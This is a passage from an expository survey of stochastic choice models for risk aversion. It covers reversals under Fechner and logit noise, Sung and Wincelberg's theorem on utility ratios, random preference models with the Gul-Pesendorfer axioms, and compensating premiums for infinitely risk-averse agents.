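| $14 against $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% | 1.16 |

Recomputing the probabilities from these parameters changes two of the published figures, from 65% to 64% and from 69% to 68%.

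In all three pairs, Anne makes the safer choice more often than Bob at the original stakes, but Bob makes it more often after the payoffs are tripled. The cause is the same as under equal noise. Multiplying every payoff by k raises the ratio of Bob's utility gap to Anne's by a factor of k^(a−b), where a is Anne's γ and b is Bob's.

If the two noise distributions differ only in scale, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, Bob makes the safer choice more often exactly when the ratio of Bob's gap to Anne's exceeds σ_B/σ_A. The noise ratio is fixed, here at 1.41, while the ratio of the gaps has no upper limit. For the sure $10, the ratio of the gaps starts at 1.10, so Bob overtakes Anne once √k exceeds 1.29. Under CARA, adding an amount c to every payoff multiplies the ratio of the gaps by e^((a−b)c), so Bob again overtakes Anne once c is large enough.

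Greater precision for Anne thus moves the reversal to higher stakes. It also means that someone who observed only the tripled lotteries and fitted this model correctly would conclude that Anne is more risk averse than Bob, although Bob made the safer choice more often every time. Sung and Wincelberg consider the general prediction implausible because it implies that the people most inclined to play safe at small stakes become the least inclined at larger ones. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Bruner, in which more risk-averse people chose dominated spreads less often.

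### Noise that varies with the lotteries too

The noise could also depend on the lotteries themselves. People may pay more attention when the stakes are high, or find lotteries with widely spread payoffs harder to judge. Sung and Wincelberg cover such cases with the model

P(X) = F( [EU(X) − EU(Y)] / σ(X, Y) ),

in which each person has their own F and their own positive noise scale σ for every pair. The ratio rule that Holt and Laury used also fits this form. Without some limit on σ, the model predicts only that people choose the lottery they prefer more than half the time. Sung and Wincelberg add one condition, which is that σ be continuous, so that pairs of nearly identical lotteries have nearly identical noise.

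Their Theorem 1 concerns two risk-averse agents, A and B, of whom A is the more risk averse in Pratt's sense. It is easiest to state for smooth utility functions. Reversals occur under every continuous choice of noise for the two agents if and only if the ratio

u_B″(x) / u_A″(x)

is unbounded. The ratio is (b/a)·x^(a−b) for two CRRA agents and (b/a)·e^((a−b)x) for two CARA agents. Both expressions grow without limit as x rises, so no continuous noise removes the reversals from either family.

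The proof begins with small risks. Replacing a sure x with an even chance of x + h and x − h lowers an agent's expected utility by about −½h²u″(x). The ratio of B's loss to A's is therefore close to the ratio of their utility functions' second derivatives at x. If that ratio is unbounded, then for any number k there is a lottery S with a spread R for which B's utility gap is more than k times A's.

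These gaps might come with very different noise. To control the noise, we can mix both S and R with any third lottery Z, so that the agent plays the chosen lottery with probability q and Z otherwise. The mixture containing R is still a spread of the one containing S. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so mixing multiplies both agents' gaps by q and leaves their ratio unchanged.

As q shrinks, both options approach Z. Continuity then forces each agent's noise scale towards a fixed number that depends on Z and not on S or R. The gaps also shrink to zero, where F is nearly a straight line, so the chance of the safer choice is approximately

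½ + F′(0) · gap / σ(Z, Z),

with each agent's own F and σ. B makes the safer choice more often whenever the ratio of B's gap to A's exceeds a constant fixed by the noise at Z. Since the ratio can be as large as one likes, some pair exceeds it.

The other half of the theorem also follows from the ratio of second derivatives. If that ratio never exceeds some number k, then k·u_A − u_B is concave, meaning its slope never increases. The expected value of a concave function is at least as high for a lottery as for its mean-preserving spread, so k times A's gap is at least B's gap. Making A's noise k times smaller than B's therefore removes every reversal on such pairs.

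It is less clear how much these reversals matter, because the proof places them where both agents choose each option about half the time. In one of Sung and Wincelberg's models, the reversals can be very small. Both agents have parameters above 1, and each agent's noise adjusts to the stakes so that multiplying all the payoffs by the same amount leaves that agent's choice probabilities unchanged. The theorem still guarantees reversals. Suppose A has γ = 3, B has γ = 2, and both options pay $1 with probability 0.99. With the remaining probability of 0.01, the safer option pays $10 and the riskier one pays $5 or $15 with equal probability. B chooses the safer option 50.03 per cent of the time and A chooses it 50.01 per cent of the time. No realistic experiment could detect that difference. The reversals for Anne and Bob are far larger, but they arise under a particular form of noise.

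The theorem also requires that payoffs can be arbitrarily large. If no payoff exceeds M, the CRRA ratio cannot exceed (b/a)·M^(a−b), and making Anne more precise than Bob by that factor prevents reversals on every pair of a lottery and its spread. The factor of 1.41 in the example guarantees this for payoffs up to about $14. Guaranteeing it for the tripled lotteries, which pay up to $66, would take a factor of 3.05. So Barseghyan and colleagues have a point when all the payoffs lie within a known range. But an analyst estimates the noise from choices and cannot set it to whatever level prevents reversals. Noise levels estimated from small stakes may also fail to prevent reversals at larger ones.

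Contextual utility falls outside the theorem because its noise scale is not continuous. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of $10,000 hardly changes a lottery but greatly widens the range of payoffs. The reversals still occur, however, for two CRRA agents with parameters above 1. Let both lotteries pay $1 with probability one half, and multiply their other payoffs by k. As k grows, each agent's utility range approaches a constant, while the ratio of B's gap to A's still grows as k^(a−b). The gaps divided by these ranges approach zero, where F is again nearly a straight line. Giving each person a separate λ therefore cannot prevent the reversals.

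### Certainty equivalents and trembles

Expected utility has no natural unit, so one alternative is to measure the gap in dollars. This removes the reversal in the table. At the original stakes, the sure $10 exceeds the certainty equivalent of the $4 or $16 lottery by $1.61 for Anne and $0.59 for Bob. Tripling the payoffs triples both amounts, so Anne still chooses the sure amount more often than Bob.

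Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals persist when noise is added to certainty equivalents instead of expected utilities. A certainty equivalent is an increasing function of expected utility, so the gap between two certainty equivalents is the expected-utility gap multiplied by the average slope of that function between the two values. Dividing σ by this slope turns noise on certainty equivalents into noise on expected utility. The new noise scale is still continuous, so Theorem 1 applies. The same argument covers any other smooth transformation of expected utility with a positive slope, even if Anne and Bob have different transformations.

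In one example, both lotteries have a 90 per cent chance of paying $1. Otherwise, the safer one pays $100, and the riskier one pays $40 or $160 with equal probability. The two certainty equivalents differ by 7 cents for Anne and 25 cents for Bob. With the same noise variances as before, now in dollars, Anne chooses the safer lottery 54 per cent of the time and Bob 60 per cent. Anne values both lotteries at about $2 because the likely $1 dominates her evaluation. Keffert and Schweizer consider such pairs a poor test of a model because Anne's preference really is weaker.

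The tremble model, which Sung and Wincelberg call the constant-error model, does avoid the reversals. In the general form above, its noise scale σ has to be proportional to the utility gap, so that the gap cancels out and the error rate stays constant. This makes σ fall to zero as the two lotteries approach equal value. But σ must be positive even when the lotteries are equally good, so no continuous σ can produce the model.

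The proof therefore fails at the mixing step. An agent who trembles 10 per cent of the time does so whether the utility gap is large or tiny, so shrinking the gaps does not move the choice probabilities towards one half. If Anne trembles no more often than Bob, she chooses the safer lottery at least as often in every pair of a lottery and its spread. This result comes from dropping the feature that attracts people to cardinal models, which is that mistakes become less common as the difference between the options grows.

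### A stronger ordering of risk aversion

The remaining approach is to change the utility functions, which has a precedent in work without noise. In 1981 Stephen Ross studied the risk premium for a spread, which is the amount one must subtract from the safer lottery to make it no better than the riskier one. A more risk-averse agent always has the larger premium when the safer lottery is a sure amount, but Ross showed that this can fail when the safer lottery is itself risky.

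Ross's solution was a stronger definition of "more risk averse". Agent A satisfies it relative to agent B if there is a single number k such that

u_B″(x)/u_A″(x) ≤ k ≤ u_B′(x)/u_A′(x)

for every x. Pratt's ordering requires only that the left-hand ratio be no larger than the right-hand one at each x, without a constant that separates them everywhere. Two different CRRA agents never meet Ross's condition over the whole range of payoffs, and nor do two different CARA agents.

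The left half of Ross's condition bounds the ratio of second derivatives, so it is enough by itself to rule out the unavoidable reversals of Theorem 1. For example, an agent with utility log(x) is more risk averse than one with utility log(10 + x). The ratio of second derivatives is x²/(10 + x)², which is always below one but approaches it as x grows. The ratio of marginal utilities is x/(10 + x), which falls to zero at small payoffs. No k can satisfy both halves of the condition, but suitable noise still prevents reversals for these two agents.

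### Utility families that allow monotone choice

The two logarithmic functions belong to one of the families that Sung and Wincelberg recommend. HARA utility has a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of the form

A(x) = 1/(m + cx),

where c is called cautiousness. Two CRRA agents have m = 0 and different values of c. The recommended version, equicautious HARA, does the opposite, giving everyone the same c and letting m vary. A lower m means more risk aversion. With the standard formula for u, the ratio of second derivatives is

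[(m_A + cx) / (m_B + cx)]^(1 + 1/c).

If m_A is below m_B, this is below one at every payoff. The number k in the proof can then equal one, so the model has no reversals between a lottery and its spread even if both agents have the same noise.

Suppose c = 1, with m = 0 for the first agent and m = 10 for the second. The utility gap between $10 and even chances of $4 and $16 is 0.223 for the first agent and 0.047 for the second. Tripling the payoffs leaves the first agent's gap at 0.223 and raises the second agent's to 0.113. As the payoffs grow further, the second agent's gap approaches 0.223 without exceeding it.

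This family limits how much people can differ in risk aversion. Relative risk aversion is x/(m + cx), which cannot exceed 1/c when m is zero or positive. If c = 1, nobody can be more risk averse than an agent with log utility. A smaller c raises the limit, but the analyst has to impose the same c on everyone, because the ratio of second derivatives is unbounded again if people differ in c. Expo-power utility, a generalisation of CARA that Holt and Laury used, fails in the same way.

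The other recommended family adds together two CRRA functions or two CARA functions. Let f be the more risk-averse of the two and g the less risk-averse one. Sung and Wincelberg write an agent's utility as w·f + (1 − w)·g, where a higher weight w on f means more risk aversion. Dividing by 1 − w does not change any preference and gives

u = g + t·f, with t = w/(1 − w).

In this form, the utility gap between a lottery and its spread is the gap under g plus t times the gap under f. Both gaps are positive, so the total rises with t, and so does the chance of choosing the safer lottery.

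Dividing utility by the weight on g matters if everyone has the same noise. Let f have γ = 2 and g have γ = 0.5, and compare two agents who put weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on f. The first agent is more risk averse, so she should be more likely to choose $10 over even chances of $4 and $16. With the division, the utility gaps in favor of $10 are 0.55 for the first agent and 0.34 for the second, so equal noise gives the right order. Without it, the gaps are 0.11 and 0.27, and equal noise produces a reversal. Choosing one of these families therefore makes it possible to avoid reversals, but the analyst still has to choose the scale or the noise correctly.

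To estimate such a model, an analyst fixes the two component functions as upper and lower bounds on risk aversion and estimates the weight for each person. The weight is harder to interpret than γ, but Sung and Wincelberg relate it to wealth and payoff size. With two CARA functions, an agent with a lower weight has the same preferences as an agent with a higher weight and more background wealth. With two CRRA functions, lowering the weight has the same effect as multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor. In the example, the agent with a weight of 0.2 ranks lotteries as the other agent would if every payoff were about 6.3 times as large.

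Sung and Wincelberg also cite Bell's work in support of these families. Someone who grows richer may come to prefer the riskier of two gambles, but it would be strange for the preference to switch back as they grew richer still. Among smooth utility functions whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, only sums of two CARA functions always rule out a second switch. The same is true of sums of two CRRA functions when the stakes are multiplied.

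An estimated weight can't be compared with the many published estimates of γ, and interpreting it requires knowing which two functions the analyst combined. It also doesn't describe a constant level of risk aversion. At a payoff of $1, the agents with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have relative risk aversion of 1.7 and 0.8, but at $100 both have about 0.5.

Some fading of this kind is necessary to avoid reversals. Suppose that Anne's relative risk aversion exceeds Bob's by at least a fixed amount at every large payoff, and that both coefficients stay between two positive bounds. As payoffs rise, the ratio of Bob's marginal utility to Anne's then grows without limit, and so does the corresponding ratio of second derivatives. Theorem 1 implies that reversals then occur under any continuous noise. An analyst who believes that some people remain more risk averse than others by a constant margin at all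 stakes must therefore accept reversals somewhere in these models.

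## What random preference models guarantee and what they exclude

Random preference models produce no reversals on single-crossing pairs, even with CRRA or CARA utility, because the shock changes the agent's risk-aversion parameter. The agent then chooses the lottery with the higher utility under that parameter, however small the utility gap between the lotteries has become.

### Why the reversals disappear

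Suppose two agents with parameters θ_L < θ_H draw shocks from the same distribution and choose between X and Y, a single-crossing pair in which X is riskier. Any shock ξ leaves the more risk-averse agent with the higher parameter, since θ_H + ξ > θ_L + ξ. In a single-crossing pair, preference never switches back from Y to X as the parameter rises, so whenever a shock leads the less risk-averse agent to prefer Y, the same shock leads the more risk-averse agent to prefer Y too. The more risk-averse agent therefore chooses Y at least as often. Apesteguia and Ballester use only this argument to prove that the model is monotone for every single-crossing pair, whatever the utility family or the distribution of the shocks.

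In the formula P(X) = Ψ(θ₀ − θ), X is chosen when the shock is below θ₀ − θ. Raising θ lowers this cut-off, so fewer values of the shock lead to X.

For X ($1 or $60) against the sure $5, the probability with logistic shocks falls quickly and never turns back.

| γ | Chance of X, random preference (λ = 4) | Chance of X, logit on expected utility (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 22% |
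| 1 | 4% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 33% |
| 5 | less than one in 200 million | 44% |

Each probability now corresponds to one value of γ, provided the analyst knows λ. Someone who picks X in 5 per cent of trials has γ = 0.92 if λ is 4. The estimate has no upper limit, and no finite estimate exists for someone who never picks X.

The proof requires both agents' shocks to have the same distribution. Suppose one agent has γ = 0.5 and λ = 4, while another, whose tastes vary less, has γ = 0.4 and λ = 8. The first agent picks X over $5 in 22 per cent of trials and the second in 15 per cent, although the first is more risk averse on average. Lowering the sure amount to $3 moves the switching point to 0.46, and the first agent then picks X in 46 per cent of trials and the second in 62 per cent.

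*Random Expected Utility Theory with a Continuum of Prizes* (Ma, 2018) gives the condition that rules this out for families such as CARA, whose utility functions can all be ranked by risk aversion. One agent chooses a sure amount at least as often as another, from every menu that contains it, if and only if the first is at least as likely to draw a risk-aversion coefficient above any given level. Two logistic distributions with different spreads always violate this condition at some level. An analyst who lets people differ in both γ and λ therefore gives up part of the guarantee.

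### What choice frequencies reveal

The analyst needs choices from two pairs to separate γ from λ. If the shocks are logistic, the agent who picks X over $5 in 22 per cent of trials and over $3 in 46 per cent must have γ = 0.5 and λ = 4. Without assuming a shape for the distribution, the analyst still learns that this agent's γ falls below 0.185 on 22 per cent of occasions and below 0.46 on 46 per cent. Each further pair gives one more point on the distribution.

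This also gives a test of the model. The chance of drawing a γ below 0.46 can't be smaller than the chance of drawing one below 0.185. So if an agent picked X less often against $3 than against $5, no distribution of γ could explain the choices. Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Random utility models with ordered types and domains*, proved that a suitable distribution exists if the choices pass all such comparisons and nobody picks an option that isn't best at any value of the parameter.

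Gul and Pesendorfer answered the same question without restricting preferences to a one-parameter family. Their agent randomly draws a utility function, which can be any function on a finite set of prizes. They found four axioms that together are necessary and sufficient for choice probabilities to come from such a model. Here ρ(x, D) denotes the probability of choosing lottery x from a menu D.

Monotonicity here is the axiom that adding options to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. It has nothing to do with risk aversion. For example, let W pay $4 with probability 0.9 and $20 with probability 0.1. Adding W to a menu of X and the sure $5 lowers the chance that the agent with γ = 0.5 and λ = 4 picks X from 22 to 19 per cent.

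Linearity is the independence axiom for probabilities. Mixing every option in D with the same lottery y, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged:

ρ(αx + (1 − α)y, αD + (1 − α){y}) = ρ(x, D).

Logit on expected utility violates this axiom, as the earlier coin-toss example with X′ and Y′ showed.

Under the extremeness axiom, the agent never picks an option that is a mixture of other options in the menu. Suppose the menu contains X, the sure $5, and a coin toss between the two. Under any expected-utility preference, the coin toss has the average utility of the other two, so it can't be the unique best option. But the logit model with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 gives the coin toss a 30 per cent chance of being chosen. The axiom also excludes people who like to randomise.

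Mixture continuity requires that choice probabilities do not jump when mixing gradually changes one menu into another. Mixing varies the probabilities of fixed prizes, so the axiom does not restrict how choice probabilities respond to small changes in payoffs.

An agent with two equally good options has no unique choice, so ties need separate treatment. Gul and Pesendorfer's main theorem assumes that ties have probability zero. The *Supplement to “Random Expected Utility”* (2006) shows that the four axioms still hold if the agent breaks ties by drawing a second utility function and using it to choose among the tied options.

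### Recovering the distribution of preferences

Gul and Pesendorfer's model also guarantees that at most one distribution of preferences fits a complete set of choice probabilities. Random rankings of arbitrary options do not guarantee this. For example, suppose half of a population ranks four options a, b, c, d and the other half ranks them b, a, d, c. If the two halves swap their orderings of c and d, the rankings become a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d, but every menu produces the same choice frequencies as before. The order of c and d does not matter if the menu contains a or b, and if it contains only c and d, half the people still choose each.

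Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof that this cannot happen with expected utility when the prizes are amounts of money. Suppose the prizes are $1, $5 and $60, with u(1) = 0 and u(60) = 1, so that v = u(5) determines the agent's preference. The agent holds a lottery that can pay any of the three prizes and is offered a trade that moves a small probability ε away from $5, with a fraction t of it going to $60 and the rest to $1. The trade changes expected utility by ε(t − v), so the agent accepts it exactly when v is below t. The acceptance rate at t is therefore the probability that v is below t, and varying t from 0 to 1 gives the whole distribution of v.

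At t = 0.1, the trade is a scaled-down version of the choice between X and the sure $5, and the agent with γ = 0.5 and λ = 4 accepts it 22 per cent of the time. With more prizes, each trade gives the distribution of one weighted sum of the unknown utilities. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all such sums determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

The proof assumes the analyst knows the exact probabilities for every such trade, which no experiment can establish. It also does not show whether the preferences vary between people or within one person.

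The result also depends on expected utility. Many theories that accommodate violations of the independence axiom keep a weaker property called betweenness, under which a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. In a diagram of lotteries over three prizes, the indifference curves are still straight lines but no longer need to be parallel. Lin shows that this makes the exchange of lower rankings possible again. Two betweenness preferences can share the indifference line through the middle prize and differ on both sides of it. Swapping their parts below the line leaves every choice probability unchanged. Only someone who observed choices from the same preference draw in two menus, one above the line and one below it, could distinguish the original population from the swapped one.

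Some theories beyond expected utility keep the uniqueness result. It holds for Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, which adds to expected utility one parameter that scales the extra utility of any payoff better than the lottery's overall value. In weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight as well as a utility, the result holds with three prizes and fails with four or more. Lin concludes that neither a small number of parameters nor closeness to expected utility guarantees uniqueness. So an analyst who gives up expected utility to fit people's choices better may no longer be able to tell which preferences produced them.

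### Predictions of zero or one

A random preference model predicts a choice with certainty when all the preferences an agent may draw agree about the pair. This happens whenever one lottery dominates the other, and also for a lottery and its mean-preserving spread if every possible draw is risk averse. With no risk-seeking draws, there are no reversals between a lottery and its spread, but only because nobody ever chooses the spread. Sung and Wincelberg therefore leave random preference models out of their main analysis.

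Logistic shocks have no lower limit, so they allow some risk-seeking draws. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the parameter is negative 12 per cent of the time, and the agent then prefers the spread. But every pair of a lottery and its mean-preserving spread has the same switching point, γ = 0, so the model predicts that the agent will choose the spread 12 per cent of the time whether the alternative to a sure $10 is an even chance of $9.99 and $10.01 or an even chance of $1 and $19. A cardinal model would predict nearly 50 per cent in the first case and usually much less in the second.

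Estimation is fragile because the model assigns zero probability to choosing a dominated lottery. If one participant chooses one even once, the likelihood of the whole data set is zero at every value of γ and λ. In the Danish data that Apesteguia and Ballester used, 4 of the 40 pairs contain a dominated option. One of these pairs offers a sure 2,000 kroner against a sure 3,850.

Their solution, which Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden had also used in 2002, is to add a tremble after the draw, so that

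P(X) = τ + (1 − 2τ)Ψ(θ₀ − θ).

Dominated lotteries are now chosen with probability τ. As long as τ is below one half and the same for everyone, the model is still monotone, because the tremble only compresses the choice probabilities towards one half. With τ = 0.05, the probability of choosing X over $5 is 25 per cent at γ = 0.5 and just above 5 per cent at γ = 2.

The tremble brings back a weak form of the estimation problem in cardinal models. Above γ = 2 the predicted probability barely changes, so the analyst can't use choices from this pair to distinguish a very risk-averse person from an extremely risk-averse one. But the probability levels off instead of reversing, so the analyst loses precision without getting the order of people by risk aversion wrong.

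### Pairs that cross twice

The monotonicity proof covers only single-crossing pairs. In an appendix, Sung and Wincelberg construct three lotteries that show what can happen otherwise.

| Lottery | With probability 0.99999 | With probability 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $20 | $10 |
| Middle | $23 or $19, equally likely | $20 or $10, equally likely |
| Wide | $27 or $17, equally likely | $20 |

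Under CARA, an agent with α below about 0.61 prefers Middle to Narrow for its higher average payoff. Between 0.61 and 1.175, the agent prefers Narrow, which almost always pays $20. Above 1.175, the tiny chance of receiving only $10 matters most, so the agent again prefers Middle, where that chance is half as large.

Suppose the shock is uniform between 0 and 0.5. An agent with a baseline α of 0.1 then always chooses Middle, one with 0.65 always chooses Narrow, and one with 1.2 always chooses Middle. The chance of choosing Narrow rises from zero to one and then falls back to zero as risk aversion increases.

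It is hard to call this a flaw in the model, because an agent with no noise would switch in the same way and neither lottery is clearly safer. The reversals in cardinal models are different because choice probabilities move in the opposite direction to preferences.

### Three or more options

With more than two options, much of the guarantee still holds. If X is riskier than every other option in the menu, the probability of choosing it falls as risk aversion rises, by the same argument as for pairs. An option of intermediate risk can first gain probability from riskier options and then lose it to safer ones as risk aversion rises. With CRRA utility, the best of X, W and the sure $5 is X when γ is below 0.14, W when γ is between 0.14 and 0.56, and the $5 when γ is higher. With λ = 4, the probability of choosing W rises from 27 per cent at γ = 0 to 37 per cent at γ = 0.5, then falls to 11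 per cent at γ = 1.

Apesteguia and Ballester call a menu ordered if every two options that are best for some agent form a single-crossing pair. In an ordered menu, more risk aversion always moves probability from riskier options to safer ones. They proved that menus are ordered in several standard experimental designs, including those in which all lotteries share the same three payoffs and those in which each lottery has a good and a bad payoff with fixed probabilities.

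In an ordered menu, a more risk-averse chooser's overall mix of outcomes can't be riskier than a less risk-averse chooser's. A risk-averse agent whose parameter lies above all the switching points prefers the more risk-averse chooser's mix, because this agent approves of every shift of probability from a riskier option to a safer one. That mix therefore can't be a mean-preserving spread of the other, since every risk-averse agent would dislike such a spread.

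The menu of Narrow, Middle and Wide is not ordered. As α rises, the best option changes from Wide to Middle at about 0.10, to Narrow at 0.61, back to Middle at 1.175 and back to Wide at 1.64. Sung and Wincelberg compare two agents with shocks uniform between 0 and 0.5. Agent B has a baseline of 0.1, so its draws lie between 0.1 and 0.6 and it always chooses Middle. Agent A has a baseline of 1.1571, so its draws lie between 1.1571 and 1.6571, all far above B's. A chooses Middle about 93 per cent of the time and Narrow and Wide about 3.6 per cent each.

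An equal mixture of Narrow and Wide is a mean-preserving spread of Middle. Replacing Middle's $23 with $27, $20 or $17, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and its $19 with $20 or $17, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, produces the mixture. Because A chooses Narrow and Wide equally often, A's overall distribution of payoffs is a mean-preserving spread of B's. A, the more risk-averse agent, therefore bears more risk, even though each choice is the best one under the preference drawn at that moment. Sung and Wincelberg call this a compound reversal.

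The effect in this example is small, and the agent is extremely risk averse. The standard deviation of A's payoff is about $2.16, compared with $2.00 for B. Someone with A's baseline parameter would value a lottery with equal chances of $10 and a larger prize at no more than $10.60, however large that prize is. The same menu produces a compound reversal under CRRA, but only with similarly extreme parameters, with a baseline γ of about 14 for A and shocks of up to 10. Sung and Wincelberg suggest that compound reversals may matter less than reversals in pairs. If the model describes a population instead of one person, it may be that nobody faces the riskier mix.

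Cardinal models can avoid compound reversals in every menu if the utility functions are suitable. Multinomial logit, for example, gives the same probabilities as an agent who chooses them to maximise expected utility plus a term that depends only on the probabilities. If agents A and B share this term but choose different probabilities, each agent's objective must be higher at their own probabilities than at the other's. Adding the two inequalities cancels the shared term and shows that the average of u_A − u_B is higher under A's mix of lotteries than under B's. If u_A − u_B is concave, A's mix therefore can't be a mean-preserving spread of B's. Equicautious HARA and the mixtures of two CARA or two CRRA functions meet this condition once the analyst scales them correctly. An analyst who cares about risk across large menus therefore has a reason to consider a cardinal model with one of these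 families.

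## Why monotonicity and continuity conflict at extreme risk aversion

In a random preference model, the probability of choosing the safer lottery rises with risk aversion on every single-crossing pair. On some of these pairs, though, the choice matters less and less to an agent as risk aversion rises past a certain level. Keffert and Schweizer argue that requiring the probability to keep rising there is unreasonable, because this requirement rules out every model in which choices respond to strength of preference. To judge their argument, we need a measure of that strength that does not depend on the scaling of u, and a description of an infinitely risk-averse agent.

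### The compensating premium

Keffert and Schweizer measure strength in money. If Y is at least as good as X for an agent with parameter θ, the compensating premium π_θ(X, Y) is the number π that solves

E[u_θ(X + π)] = E[u_θ(Y)],

where X + π is the lottery X with π added to every payoff. If X is better, one adds the money to Y instead and puts a minus sign in front of the result. A positive premium therefore means that the agent prefers Y, and a premium of zero means indifference. The equation always has exactly one solution, because expected utility rises with π and a large enough addition makes the worse lottery dominate the better one.

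For the running pair, X ($1 or $60) against Y (a sure $5), the premium is −$1.90 at γ = 0, since X pays $1.90 more on average. It rises to zero at γ = 0.185, $1.60 at γ = 0.5, $2.77 at γ = 1, $3.54 at γ = 2 and $3.87 at γ = 5. The gap in expected utility, by contrast, starts to shrink at γ = 0.75.

Pratt's older risk premium instead subtracts money from the safer lottery, which is not always possible. Keffert and Schweizer give the example of an agent with γ = 0.5 who chooses between $2 for sure and equal chances of $1 and $10. CRRA utility is not defined for negative payoffs, so one can subtract at most $1 from the lottery, and the agent still prefers what is left (equal chances of nothing and $9) to the sure $2. Adding money to the worse option has no such limit.

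Under CARA utility, the compensating premium is the difference between the two lotteries' certainty equivalents. In Apesteguia and Ballester's comparison of a lottery over $1 and $21 with an even chance of $1 or $5, the premium therefore rises to a peak of about $1.10 and then falls as risk aversion increases.

### The infinitely risk-averse agent

The infinitely risk-averse agent is the limit as γ or α goes to infinity, and values every lottery at its worst payoff. This agent values a sure $5 at $4 more than X and is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same worst payoff, regardless of their other payoffs and the probabilities.

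No expected-utility function represents the preferences of an infinitely risk-averse agent. An expected-utility maximiser who ranks $60 above $5 and $5 above $1 must prefer a gamble between $60 and $1 to a sure $5 if the chance of $1 is small enough. The infinitely risk-averse agent values the gamble at $1 even when the chance of $1 is one in a billion, and so still prefers the sure $5.

Keffert and Schweizer show that if every agent above some level of risk aversion strictly prefers Y to X, the limiting agent still prefers Y, unless the two lotteries have the same worst payoff, in which case the limiting agent is indifferent. The premium changes continuously with θ, and its limit is the worst payoff of Y minus the worst payoff of X.

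This indifference differs from the one that logit on expected utility seems to produce, where the probabilities tend to one half even on pairs for which the limiting agent has a strong preference. That limit depends on how u is scaled. If the CARA function is multiplied by e^(10α), which changes no preferences, the expected utility of any lottery with a payoff below $10 tends to minus infinity instead of zero. Rescaling u does not change certainty equivalents. In a logit model on certainty equivalents with λ = 1, the chance of choosing the sure $5 over X tends to 1/(1 + e^(−4)), or 98 per cent, which is also what the formula gives for the limiting agent.

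### A preference that fades

Keffert and Schweizer's argument centres on two lotteries with the same worst payoff. X pays $4, $9 or $12 with equal chances. Y pays $4 with probability 1/3 and $10 with probability 2/3. Because both give a one-third chance of $4, the independence axiom implies that an expected-utility agent prefers X to Y exactly when they prefer an even chance of $9 or $12 to a sure $10. The certainty equivalent of that even chance falls from $10.50 to $9 as risk aversion rises, so it passes $10 once, at γ = 4.91 under CRRA and at α = 0.48 under CARA. The pair is single-crossing, and every agent above the switching point strictly prefers Y.

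The infinitely risk-averse agent is indifferent because both lotteries can pay $4, so the premium is zero in the limit. Because the premium is also zero at the switching point and positive above it, it must peak in between. Keffert and Schweizer locate the peak at γ = 6.00 under CRRA and α = 0.65 under CARA.

The table shows how the shared $4 affects a CRRA agent's preference. The middle column gives the premium for a sure $10 over an even chance of $9 or $12, with no risk of $4. The right column gives the premium for Y over X.

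| γ | Premium for $10 over $9 or $12 | Premium for Y over X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 cents | 0.016 cents |
| 6 | 8.9 cents | 0.077 cents |
| 7 | 16 cents | 0.059 cents |
| 10 | 34 cents | 0.009 cents |
| 20 | 64 cents | 0.000003 cents |

Without the risk of $4, the preference for the safe option keeps growing towards its limit of $1, but with that risk the same agents are almost indifferent. They value an extra dollar so much more when the payoff is $4 than when it is $9 or $12 that a tiny addition to every payoff, including the $4, makes up for the less attractive upside. The example is a proof of principle, since the amounts are very small. Even at its peak, the CRRA premium is less than a tenth of a cent, which no experiment could detect, and the CARA premium peaks at about half a cent. The $1.10 in Apesteguia and Ballester's pair shows that the rise and fall can also be large.

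Economists knew of this pattern in models without noise. In *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth*, Romer, Kihlstrom and Williams (1981) asked how much mean wealth a person facing two independent wealth risks would give up to remove one and keep the other. If one person is more risk averse than another in Pratt's sense, the first will give up more, as long as at least one of them has absolute risk aversion that does not increase with wealth. They also gave an example where both have increasing absolute risk aversion and the result fails. In the same year, Ross dropped independence and reached his stronger ordering of risk aversion.

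Risk-averse CRRA agents have decreasing absolute risk aversion, so for them the problem in Keffert and Schweizer's pair comes from the lack of independence. X adds a coin toss to Y that takes away $1 or adds $2, but only when Y pays $10. If the same coin toss is also added to the $4 payoff, the riskier lottery pays $3 or $6 with probability 1/6 each and $9 or $12 with probability 1/3 each. At γ = 6, the premium for Y is then 51 cents instead of less than a tenth of a cent. It keeps rising with γ, as Romer and colleagues' result implies, and approaches $1 because the worst payoffs of the two lotteries are now $3 and $4.

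### The conflict

A short argument shows why no model can have everything on such a pair. Let Y be the safer lottery in a single-crossing pair whose lotteries share their worst payoff, and let P(θ) be the chance that an agent with parameter θ chooses Y. Suppose that at some value θ₁ the agent chooses Y more than half the time, so that P(θ₁) = ½ + δ for some positive δ. If the model is monotone, P never falls as θ rises, and so

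P(θ) ≥ ½ + δ for every θ above θ₁.

Since P cannot exceed one, it converges as θ grows, and its limit is at least ½ + δ. But the infinitely risk-averse agent is indifferent between the two lotteries. If an indifferent agent chooses each lottery half the time, continuity at infinity requires P to converge to ½. The model therefore cannot be both monotone on this pair and continuous at infinity.

The assumption that some agent chooses Y more than half the time is hard to avoid. It holds in all the models with pair-specific noise that Sung and Wincelberg study as weak utility models, because there an agent chooses a lottery at least half the time exactly when it is at least as good as the alternative. It also holds in random preference models, because the chance of drawing a parameter above the switching point approaches one as θ rises.

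Logit on certainty equivalents is continuous here but not monotone, and the reverse holds for the random preference model and the tremble. Apesteguia and Ballester had criticized the certainty-equivalent model because its probabilities return to one half on pairs like this. Keffert and Schweizer reply that this return may be appropriate, since the limiting agent is indifferent. They consider such a pair poorly suited to measuring risk aversion, and propose requiring monotonicity only on pairs whose premium never falls as risk aversion rises.

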